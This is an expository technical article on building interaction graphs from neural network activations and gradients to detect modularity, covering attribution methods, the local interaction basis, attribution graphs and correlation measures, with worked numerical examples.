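# Modularity of interaction graphs built from neural network activations

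## What an interaction graph is and what counts as a module

An interaction graph represents a trained neural network as nodes, which are parts of the network, and edges, which record how strongly those parts affect one another while the network runs on real data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, build these graphs to find out whether a network is modular, meaning that it splits into groups of parts that interact mostly with one another. A modular network would be much easier to understand, because a person could study one group at a time and then combine the findings. Nobody designs these groups, since in most networks every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, and training alone determines which connections matter.

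### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a ReLU neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

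Most language models are transformers, which have a few more parts. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. Every component takes its input from this vector and adds its output back. MLP layers work within one position, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side, each with its own weights for choosing which positions to draw on. Since all components share one residual stream, a neuron in layer 2 can directly affect a neuron in layer 14, so a graph of a transformer may need edges that skip layers.

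Neurons and attention heads could serve as nodes, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this and the superposition hypothesis that many researchers use to explain it. According to the hypothesis, a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, treated as one variable of the computation. For example, if a layer of two neurons represents a quantity as the sum of their activations, the feature is the diagonal direction, and neither neuron represents the quantity alone.

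A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that these features are on average easier to interpret than neurons. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it computes a component's output from that component's input, so it can replace an MLP layer. Both are approximations, and their errors can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A graph of SAE features leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

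### Weight graphs and interaction graphs

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Each edge can have a number, called its weight, and a node's weighted degree is the sum of the weights of its edges. For example, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) contains a graph whose nodes are the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2. Two heads share an edge if the analysis selected at least one of three possible channels between them, and the edge's weight is the number of channels selected. A head's weighted degree is the total number of selected channels between it and other heads.

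The edges of a weight graph are computed only from the network's parameters. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) built one by connecting each pair of neurons in adjacent layers with an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. They left out the biases.

Building an interaction graph also requires a dataset. Researchers run the network on many inputs and set the strength of each edge to a single number measuring how much its two nodes interact across those inputs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) uses squared correlations between activations. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to estimate how much one node contributes to another. Changing the dataset changes the interaction graph but not the weight graph.

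The same edge can have very different strengths in a weight graph and an interaction graph. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an outgoing weight of 5, the largest in its layer, and a bias so negative that the neuron fires on no input in the dataset. In the weight graph, this edge is the strongest in the layer. In a gradient-based interaction graph, where the neuron's activation is multiplied by its downstream effect, the edge has strength zero.

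Something similar happens in real models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) computed connection weights between the transcoder features of an 18-layer language model and found that features that never fire together on data can still have large weights between them, which it calls interference. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. When the connections were rescaled by co-activation, meaning how often and how strongly the two features were active together, more of the top connections made sense. But some connections with extremely small weights then ranked near the top because of co-activation alone.

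The other example is a ReLU neuron with incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10, the activation becomes ten times as large, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase exactly, so the network computes the same function. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) sets out the general rule. In the weight graph, however, the neuron's weighted degree rises from 1.6 to 8.08, and the share from incoming weights rises from 50% to 99%. A clustering algorithm will then tend to group the neuron with its inputs.

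Filan and colleagues faced this problem when they trained networks to be more clusterable. Training would have exploited such rescalings, which do not make a network more modular "in any real sense", so they kept the size of each neuron's incoming weights fixed. More generally, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many different parameter settings implement the same function, and argue that raw parameters therefore obscure the computation.

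Measuring on data removes some of this arbitrariness, but not all of it. With the gradient-based edges of *The Local Interaction Basis*, the rescaled neuron's outgoing edges keep their strength because its activation is ten times larger and the next layer is ten times less sensitive to it. Its incoming edges become ten times stronger because they measure influence on the larger activation. Correlations do not change. The activation's variance grows a hundredfold, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) notes that rescaling neurons independently can reorder their ranking by variance almost arbitrarily.

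### Communities and modules

Writers on this subject use "module" in two senses. In the graph-theoretic sense, set out in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a module is a group of nodes with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to the rest of the graph. The sense from neuroscience is based on function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls it functional specialization when a particular function consistently recruits only one part of a system, and modularity when that specialization is very pronounced.

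Here, a community is any group of nodes that a clustering algorithm returns, regardless of what the group does. A module is a group of nodes that performs a function of its own. An algorithm can compute communities for any graph, including a random one, so finding out whether a community is a module requires an experiment on the network's behaviour.

Structural and functional modularity can differ. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes a hand-crafted network of sub-networks, with adjustable sparsity in the connections between them. Specialization rose with structural separation, but only extreme separation guaranteed it, and a network could have moderately high structural modularity with almost no functional modularity.

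The early results on weight graphs leave a similar gap. Filan and colleagues trained small image classifiers, pruned away 90% of the weights and divided each network into 12 clusters. They scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut, which is low when little edge weight crosses between clusters. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives, roughly, the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster. For networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout, a common training technique, this share was about 70%, compared with about 77% after the team shuffled the weights within each layer. All five networks scored better than all 50 of their shuffled versions, so training had produced some structure. But a cluster with 70% of its edge weight going elsewhere is hardly a separate part. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the study,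 describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues also looked for a link between a network's clusters and its tasks. They expected more clustering when a task had separable parts, so they trained some networks to add, modulo 10, the class numbers of two half-width images placed side by side. With digits, the n-cut of these networks was 0.72 below that of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 for networks that always saw two images of the same class. With pictures of clothing, the figures were 0.41 and 0.35, which is much weaker support. They also mixed two unrelated datasets. If separate regions of the network had handled separate kinds of input, the n-cut should have fallen below that for either dataset alone, but it did not.

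### Ablation

The usual experiment is ablation, which means removing part of the network and measuring what changes. To ablate a neuron, one sets its activation to zero, or to its mean over the dataset, and compares the output with the intact network's. One can also ablate a single edge by removing a node's activation from the input to one node in the next layer, while the others still receive it. Ablating a whole community shows whether it is necessary for some behaviour, and ablating everything else in the same layers shows whether it is sufficient. A fair test also ablates random groups of the same size, because removing enough neurons of any kind will do some harm.

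Ablation is an imperfect test because the damaged network can have activations that may never occur in normal use, and these may cause part of the harm. A group can also contain redundant members, so removing one has no effect even though the group matters.

Neuroscientists have a stricter standard called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this standard to recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, assigning neurons to two unrelated tasks gave a dissociation index of 0.00, and a search for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. Ablating directions instead of neurons gave 0.37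 when the method could only rotate the coordinates, and 0.47 when it could also stretch and skew them. So a network may have modules that no grouping of its neurons would reveal, and the choice of nodes can determine whether clustering finds them. However, Saha and colleagues knew the two tasks in advance and trained the method to separate them, an advantage that community detection lacks.

### From network science to graphs of features

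Community detection came to neural networks from network science, where Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan published the modularity score in 2004. Filan and colleagues applied a different method, spectral clustering, to weight graphs. It groups nodes using the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the graph. In the same year as that work, Hod and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, clustered networks by activation correlations as well as by weights. *The Local Interaction Basis* later redefined the nodes, using new coordinates for each layer that were meant to make interactions sparse. By 2025 Ameisen and colleagues were drawing attribution graphs, which trace how active transcoder features contribute to the output on a single prompt. They grouped similar features into supernodes by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

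The order of work is much the same across these studies. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, went through all of it on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model:

1. Choose the nodes. They took the MLP neurons in the first 30 of the model's 32 layers.
2. Measure the edges. On each of ten million prompts they used gradients to find the five most influential neurons per layer, then counted how often two neurons made the list together.
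3. Choose a score for the clustering algorithm to maximise. The best known is the modularity score Q, the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share that a null model would put there. They used a different score, the Constant Potts Model, at six settings of its resolution parameter.
4. Set a threshold for edges. They dropped pairs that occurred together fewer than five times, or not much more often than the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict.
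5. Compare with chance. Many studies compare the score of the whole graph with that of a randomised one. Here the correction for chance was already in the edges.
6. Test the communities by ablation, on prompts that played no part in finding them.

One of the resulting communities has six neurons, each in a different layer, and after the article "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of removing neurons by the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after, which is zero if nothing changes. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, which gave a median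 of 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a study of single neurons could easily have missed the group.

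## Measuring interactions with gradients and attributions

Influence between nodes runs from earlier layers to later ones, and researchers usually estimate it from derivatives because they take little compute to calculate. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the derivative of one chosen quantity with respect to every node before it. Ablation would need a separate run of the network for each node.

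### From the Jacobian to integrated gradients

The Jacobian between two adjacent layers is the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂fⱼ, where fⱼ is the activation of node j in the earlier layer and Fᵢ is the function that computes node i in the later layer from all the activations in the earlier one. An entry of 0.5 means that a small increase in node j raises node i by half as much. In a ReLU layer, the entry equals the weight from j to i on inputs where node i is active and zero on all other inputs, so the Jacobian depends on the input even though the weights are fixed.

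*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses Jacobian entries to measure how the features entering an MLP layer affect the features leaving it. With 32,000 SAE features on each side, the Jacobian for each token has about a billion entries. But the SAEs keep only the k strongest features active at each token. The experiments use k = 32, so only the 1,024 entries between active features need to be computed, and the rest count as zero.

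A Jacobian entry is only a rate of change. If node j has an activation of 0.01, it has little effect on node i even when the entry is 5. The entry also depends on the units of node j, and would shrink tenfold for the rescaled neuron described earlier. Multiplying the derivative by the activation solves both problems. The product, fⱼ · ∂Fᵢ/∂fⱼ, is an attribution, an estimate of how much of node i's value on this input comes from node j. If Fᵢ is linear, the attribution is exactly how much node i's value would fall if node j were set to zero.

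Gradient times activation can be wrong for nonlinear functions. Suppose node i computes ReLU(z − 1) and its only input z is 3. The output is 2 and the derivative is 1, so gradient times activation gives 3, more than the whole output. The error comes from using the derivative at z = 3 for the whole range from 0 to 3, although the function is flat below z = 1.

Integrated gradients use the average derivative along the way instead. The formula that Bushnaq and colleagues use for the edges of LIB graphs is

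Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ at z = α·f(x)) dα

where f(x) is the whole vector of activations in the earlier layer on input x. As α goes from 0 to 1, all these activations grow together from zero to their actual values. In the example, the derivative is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. Its average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is the output.

The path matters even more when a network multiplies two quantities. If a node computes z₁ · z₂ and the inputs are 2 and 3, gradient times activation gives 6 for each input, so the attributions add up to 12 although the output is 6. Integrated gradients give 3 for each input, which adds up to the output.

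The method comes from economics, where Eric Friedman developed it in 2004 for sharing costs, and Sundararajan and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2017. Bushnaq and colleagues chose it because they know of no other method that has all five of the properties they want:

- The result depends only on the function, however the code computes it.
- A node that makes a difference to the output gets some of the credit.
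- The attributions add up to the output (completeness).
- The attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions.
- The attributions behave consistently when the coordinates change.

Strictly, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its value at the start of the path. The path can start at zero or at the average activation. But averages are not consistent across layers, because a nonlinear layer given the previous layer's average activations usually does not produce its own average. It is also debatable whether derivatives near zero should count as much as derivatives near the actual activations, because the network's activations may never be close to zero.

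### Why one gradient is enough for a ReLU layer

Approximating the integral normally takes one backward pass for each of several values of α. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this for ReLU layers by adding a node with a constant activation of 1 to each layer and turning each bias into a weight from that node. The layer then computes ReLU(Wf), where W is the weight matrix and f is the vector of activations, including the constant.

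Multiplying f by some α between 0 and 1 shrinks every neuron's total by the same factor but keeps its sign, so the same neurons fire. Since the derivatives of a ReLU layer depend only on which neurons fire, they are the same all along the path. The average derivative therefore equals the derivative at the end of the path, where α = 1, so integrated gradients reduce to gradient times activation.

This changes the attributions as well as the amount of computation. In the earlier example, the node now computes ReLU(z − c), where c is the constant 1. The attribution to z rises from 2 to 3, and the attribution to c is −1, so the total is still 2. The attribution to z changes because the path now takes z and c to zero together, whereas before it took only z to zero and left the bias unchanged.

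The shortcut is exact only for ReLU and similar functions. Bushnaq and colleagues found it a good approximation for GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, and used it throughout. In attention layers, which multiply input-dependent quantities, a single gradient can count the same effect twice, as in the 2 × 3 example. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradient times activation, on the MLP neurons of language models, and corrects for this double counting by halving the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations elementwise. For inputs of 2 and 3, halving attributes 3 to each input, the same as integrated gradients.

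### Averaging over a dataset

An attribution is computed for one input, but an interaction graph has one number per edge, so the attributions must be combined across inputs. A plain average is a poor summary because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If node j contributes +1, −1, +1 and −1 to node i on four inputs, the mean is 0, even though j affects i on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared attribution, which is 1 in this example. They describe it as the simplest alternative to adding the attributions up, and leave open whether another average would be better.

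The RMS discards the sign, so an edge of strength 1 may represent a node that always excites its target, always inhibits it, or does each half the time. It also discards which inputs caused the interaction. The RMS is 1 if the attribution is 1 on each of 100 inputs, and also if it is 10 on one input and 0 on the other 99. Squaring gives more weight to rare, strong interactions than averaging the absolute values, which would give 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The RMS also loses completeness, because the strengths of a node's incoming edges need not add up to anything meaningful.

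In a transformer, the average must also cover influence between token positions, so the edge strength becomes

Eᵢⱼ = √( average over inputs x and positions s of ( Σₜ Aᵢₛ,ⱼₜ(x) )² )

where Aᵢₛ,ⱼₜ(x) is the attribution of node i at position s to node j at position t. The sum over source positions t comes before the squaring, so contributions from different positions can still cancel. If "not" at position 2 adds 1 to a node at position 9 through some feature, and the same feature at position 5 subtracts 1, the feature counts as having no effect at position 9. In an MLP layer only the terms with t = s are non-zero.

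This formula takes a lot of compute because each node in the later layer needs a backward pass from each of the T positions, and each pass covers up to T source positions. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce the computation with random signs, a technique from physics. Suppose a node's attributions at two target positions are 3 and 1, so the sum of squares is 9 + 1 = 10. If we give each attribution a random sign, add them and square the result, we get (3 + 1)² = 16 when the signs agree and (3 − 1)² = 4 when they differ. The average is 10, which matches the sum of squares. In general, squaring the signed sum produces the squares plus cross terms between positions, and the cross terms average out to zero.

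The backward pass can start from a signed sum of a node's activations at all positions as easily as from its activation at one, so one pass replaces T passes and the computation grows with T instead of T². For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the length in the GPT-2 experiments, that is about a thousand times less computation. More random draws per input would reduce the noise in the estimate. But an extra input reduces it just as much and also adds new data, so Bushnaq and colleagues used a single draw per input in all their experiments.

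### The choice of nodes decides the graph

Everything so far takes the nodes as given. Yet the same computation can produce very different graphs depending on which directions serve as nodes.

In a simple example, two layers have two nodes each and are connected by two separate channels. One channel passes its input on unchanged (y₁ = x₁) and the other passes on a fifth of it (y₂ = 0.2x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the RMS edge strengths are 1 and 0.2, and the other two edges are zero. Rotating both layers by 45 degrees replaces the earlier layer's nodes with u₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the later layer's nodes with v₁ and v₂, the same combinations of y₁ and y₂. In terms of the new inputs, v₁ = 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂.

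| Original nodes | from x₁ | from x₂ | Rotated nodes | from u₁ | from u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to y₁ | 1 | 0 | to v₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| to y₂ | 0 | 0.2 | to v₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The original graph has two communities with no edges between them. In the rotated graph, every node connects to both nodes in the other layer, and 40% of the total edge strength crosses between the pairs, so only a slight preference for one pairing remains. Yet the layers carry the same information and compute the same function. Integrated gradients do not solve this problem, because they correctly divide credit among whichever coordinates are used.

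There is some reason to keep the original coordinates for the neurons inside an MLP layer, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, where a rotation like the one above could be hiding modules.

### Constructing the local interaction basis

LIB is an attempt to find the rotation that undoes such mixing. The construction starts at the last layer, where Bushnaq and colleagues centre the activations and rotate them onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then work backwards, and in each earlier layer they go through the same steps:

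1. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean over the dataset.
2. Rotate onto the principal components, and drop any direction with almost no variance.
3. Divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all have variance 1. This is called whitening.
4. On every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's LIB features with respect to the whitened coordinates. Stack all these Jacobians into one tall matrix.
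5. Rotate onto the right singular vectors of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them across the dataset. Drop any direction to which it hardly responds.
6. Multiply each coordinate by its singular value, which measures that response. Features that matter more to the next layer now have larger activations.

The method must work backward through the layers because step 4 uses the features already chosen for the next layer. Whitening comes before the second rotation because once every direction has variance 1, a further rotation cannot make the coordinates correlated again. The whole change of coordinates is f̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U H f, where H centres the activations, U rotates them onto the principal components, D contains the variances, V rotates onto the singular vectors, and Λ contains the squared singular values.

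The tall matrix never has to be stored. With 50,000 inputs and 60 nodes in each layer, it would have 3 million rows, but its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of a 60-by-60 matrix that can be built up one input at a time. In transformers the random signs help again, and in MLP layers a single draw gives this smaller matrix exactly, because no gradient runs between positions. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried random signs across the features of the next layer, but the error was large even with as many draws as features, so they compute the sum over those features in full. For GPT-2 small, they took the principal components from 50,000 sequences. Limited computing power restricted the Jacobians to 500 sequences, which took about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

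In the example with two channels, the construction recovers the original graph. The later layer varies most along v₁ + v₂ and least along v₁ − v₂, with variances of 1 and 0.04. These directions are y₁ and y₂ up to scale and sign. In the earlier layer, the inputs have variance 1, so whitening changes nothing, and the right singular vectors are the directions of x₁ and x₂, with singular values 1 and 0.2. The two cross edges vanish. Bushnaq and colleagues prove in their paper on degeneracy that cross edges always vanish when the layers are linear, because the matrix between any two adjacent layers becomes diagonal.

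They also show for a close relative of LIB that the starting coordinates do not matter. Any invertible linear change to a layer's activations leads to the same features, apart from flipped signs, as long as no two directions are exactly equally important. The argument carries over to LIB. So multiplying a neuron's activation by ten, which made its incoming gradient-based edges ten times stronger, has no effect on a LIB graph. (If the two channels had equal gains, the method could not tell x₁ and x₂ from any rotation of them.)

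No such proof exists for nonlinear layers. The singular vectors always give the sparsest possible interactions on a single input, but the best directions differ between inputs, so stacking the Jacobians finds only a compromise. Bushnaq and colleagues call their choice a guess at the best basis for the dataset.

LIB assumes that each layer depends only on the one before it, but transformer components all use a shared residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the residual stream as part of every layer, so a component's effect on a much later one appears as a chain of edges through the layers in between.

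The other adjustment concerns layer norm, which rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer by dividing every coordinate by the standard deviation of all the coordinates. Changing one feature changes the standard deviation and therefore every output, so a plain interaction graph would link everything to everything at each layer norm, and no community could stay separate. Splitting the operation in two avoids this. The first half computes the variance and adds it as an extra node, and the second half divides the other features by the square root of the variance. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this node out of the LIB rotations. Each feature then needs only an edge to its own continuation and an edge to or from the variance node. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is about 3,000 edges instead of nearly 590,000.

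A LIB layer cannot have more features than dimensions, so it cannot represent features in superposition. Apollo Research, which developed the method, says it deliberately began with the simplest theory. Apollo reports that LIB helped on small test networks but not on language models.

Farnik and colleagues combine sparse interactions with a larger dictionary. They train two SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input and one on its output, and add a penalty on the size of the Jacobian entries between them. On a small language model, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, and the features reconstructed the activations almost as well. But because the training directly selects for sparse interactions, finding sparse interactions afterwards is weaker evidence about the network than finding them between features chosen for another reason.

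### Edges for a single prompt

Attribution graphs use the same product of activation and derivative, but each graph describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and freeze the remaining nonlinear parts. The attention patterns (which determine how much each position draws on every other) and the layer-norm denominators keep their values from that prompt. Fixed error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

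After this freezing, the path from one feature's output to the next feature's input is linear. The strength of an edge from source s to target t is aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the derivative of the target's total input with respect to aₛ. One backward pass from the target, stopped at every frozen nonlinearity, gives all its incoming edges. Their strengths add up to the target's total input before its activation function, so the graph satisfies completeness without computing an integral.

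Unlike the edges of a LIB graph, the edges of an attribution graph also keep their sign, can skip layers, and measure only direct effects, leaving out any that pass through other features. A feature that is active at two positions appears as two nodes. A LIB graph has a node for the variance in layer norm, but an attribution graph treats that variance as a constant and so omits effects that run through it.

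Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the word's first letter. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect that a graph with frozen attention cannot include.

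The edges predict fairly well how ablating one feature changes another in the model. Ameisen and colleagues scored pairs of features by how much the earlier one influences the later one along all paths in the graph. They then ablated the earlier feature in the original model and measured the change in the later one. The scores and the measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72.

### What pooling prompts gains and loses

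Communities are groups that interact repeatedly, so finding them requires many inputs. A single input also gives no meaningful way to choose the directions, because one could always pick an axis along the layer's activation vector. Every other coordinate would then be zero, so integrated gradients would assign all the credit to that axis, and each input would have its own feature. We can learn how the network is organised only from a set of directions that works for many inputs.

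But pooling can also create paths that the network never uses. If feature A drives B only in French text, and B drives C only in computer code, the averaged graph contains a path from A to C that no single prompt's graph contains. Single-prompt graphs avoid this problem, but each describes only one prompt.

Attribution-graph edges can also be averaged over prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried two averages for the part of an edge that runs directly through the residual stream. This part is V · aₛ, where V is a fixed weight between the two features and aₛ is the source's activation. Activations are never negative, so this part never changes sign between prompts, and positive and negative values cannot cancel in the average. The first measure, expected residual attribution, averages V · aₛ over all prompts, counting it as zero where the target is inactive. The second weights each prompt by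 the target's activation aₜ, giving V · E(aₜaₛ)/E(aₜ), where E is the average over the data.

Suppose two features are both active on 1% of prompts and both inactive on the rest. When active, the source has an activation of 3 and the target has an activation of 5, and the weight between them is 2. The expected residual attribution is 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06. The target-weighted version is 3 × 2 = 6 because it averages only over prompts where the target is active, so it picks up rare interactions that a plain average makes negligible. Neither measure includes effects carried by attention.

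ADAG pools prompts at a later stage. Arora and colleagues first measure how similar two neurons' attributions to the input tokens and the output are within each prompt, then average these similarities over the prompts where both neurons appear in the graph. A pair that appears together in one prompt can therefore score as high as a pair that appears together in every prompt, whereas taking the RMS over the whole dataset would lower the rare pair's score.

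How much weight to give rare, large values depends on the purpose, and *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) makes this adjustable. Its software scores each feature on several rephrasings of the same fact and pools the scores with a power mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 this is the RMS, which favours a feature that reacts strongly to any one phrasing. With p = ½ it favours features that react to many of the phrasings. In the earlier example of a value of 10 on one input out of 100, changing p from 2 to ½ lowers the result from 1 to 0.001, while a value of 1 on every input gives 1 either way. Friedman and Song released the software without testing it.

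### Where first-order measures mislead

All these edges are first-order measures, which use derivatives to assign each source its own share of the credit. Farnik and colleagues tested how reliable this is in an MLP layer with their features. About 88% of the functions from one input feature to one output feature were linear, so the derivative describes them completely. But in about 2.5% of the cases they sampled, changing the input feature had a large effect even though the derivative was near zero.

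A neuron may respond only when two inputs are both active. Let z₁ and z₂ each be 0 or 1, and let a neuron compute ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), which is positive only when both are 1. In that case, each input has an attribution of 1 and the constant node has −1. Without the bias, the neuron would add its inputs, and each would still have an attribution of 1. The edges from z₁ and z₂ are therefore the same for both neurons, and the graph does not show that one needs both inputs while the other responds to either. The attributions of z₁ and z₂ also sum to 2, which overestimates the effect of removing both inputs, since the first neuron's output would fall only from 1 to 0.

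Inputs can also be redundant. Suppose that two ReLU layers together compute z₁ + z₂ but cap the result at 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change in either doesn't affect the output, so gradient times activation is zero for both, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. Integrated gradients would normally attribute ½ to each input. With folded biases, however, the cap shrinks along with the inputs, so the derivatives with respect to the inputs stay at zero along the path and the constant node receives the entire attribution. Drawing the graph one layer at a time avoids the problem, because both inputs then have strong edges to the neurons in between. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise recommend choosing layers that are close together.

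Derivative-based measures also miss inhibition that silences a neuron. If one input adds 2 to a ReLU neuron and another subtracts 3, the neuron's output and all its derivatives are zero. The second input silenced the neuron, but its edge has zero strength on this prompt. Averaging over prompts helps only if the neuron fires on some of them. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when studying hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

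Joint effects are normal in attention. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on the product of a query from the first and a key from the second, so a feature at one position has no effect without a matching feature at the other. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the attribution graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output, but not that the head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest computing attributions for pairs of features, one from each position, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

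## Measuring interactions by correlated activity

To measure interactions by correlation, researchers run the network on a dataset, record every node's activation on each input, and give two nodes a strong edge if their activations rise and fall together. This requires no backward passes. Unlike gradients, correlations can also link two nodes when neither feeds into the other, which is usually the case for nodes in the same layer.

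### Correlation between activations

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. For nodes i and j it is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² · Σ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² )

where xᵢ is the activation of node i on one input, x̄ᵢ is its average over the dataset, and the sums run over all inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1. The denominator cancels the units, which is why rescaling a neuron does not change its correlations. Without the denominator, the measure is the covariance (up to a constant factor), which does depend on the units.

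Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. Suppose one neuron has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs, and another has 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They always rise together, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.82. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the activations, and here it is exactly 1. Hod and colleagues used the squared Spearman correlation as edge strength, because networks are nonlinear and they saw no reason to expect straight-line relationships between arbitrary neurons. They computed the correlations from each neuron's value before the ReLU, because they expected the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is absent.

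### Counting co-activations of sparse features

An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so researchers often record only whether it fires. Two features then give a table of four counts, here for 1,000 tokens:

| | B fires | B is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A is silent | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Here it is 20 / (20 + 30 + 20) = 0.29.

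The phi coefficient also uses the tokens on which neither fires:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁· m₀· m·₁ m·₀)

The four counts in the numerator are the cells of the table (m₁₀ is the number of tokens where A fires and B does not), and the denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. In the example, φ = (20 × 930 − 30 × 20) / √(50 × 950 × 40 × 960) = 18,000 / 42,708 = 0.42. Phi is the Pearson correlation for variables that can only be 0 or 1.

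If A and B were independent, they would fire together on about 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2 tokens, and phi would be 0. The Jaccard overlap does not correct for chance. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would fire together on about 250 tokens, giving a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, which is higher than for the related pair in the table. A Jaccard graph therefore tends to connect common features to each other even when they are unrelated. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the raw co-occurrence count with a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds chance.

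Phi can understate how closely two features are linked when one is much rarer than the other. If a feature fires on 10 tokens, always alongside a feature that fires on 100, phi is only 0.30. The overlap coefficient, which divides the joint count by the count of the rarer feature, is 1.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compared five such measures on about 16,000 SAE features of the language model Gemma-2-2b. All five produced a group of features for code and mathematics, and the groups based on phi agreed best with the features' directions. The study counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Blocks this long link features that share a topic, even if the features never fire on the same token.

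### Direction and indirect links

Correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of influence between two nodes. In a feedforward network, the order of the layers partly makes up for this. But two nodes may also be connected by an edge even though neither influences the other.

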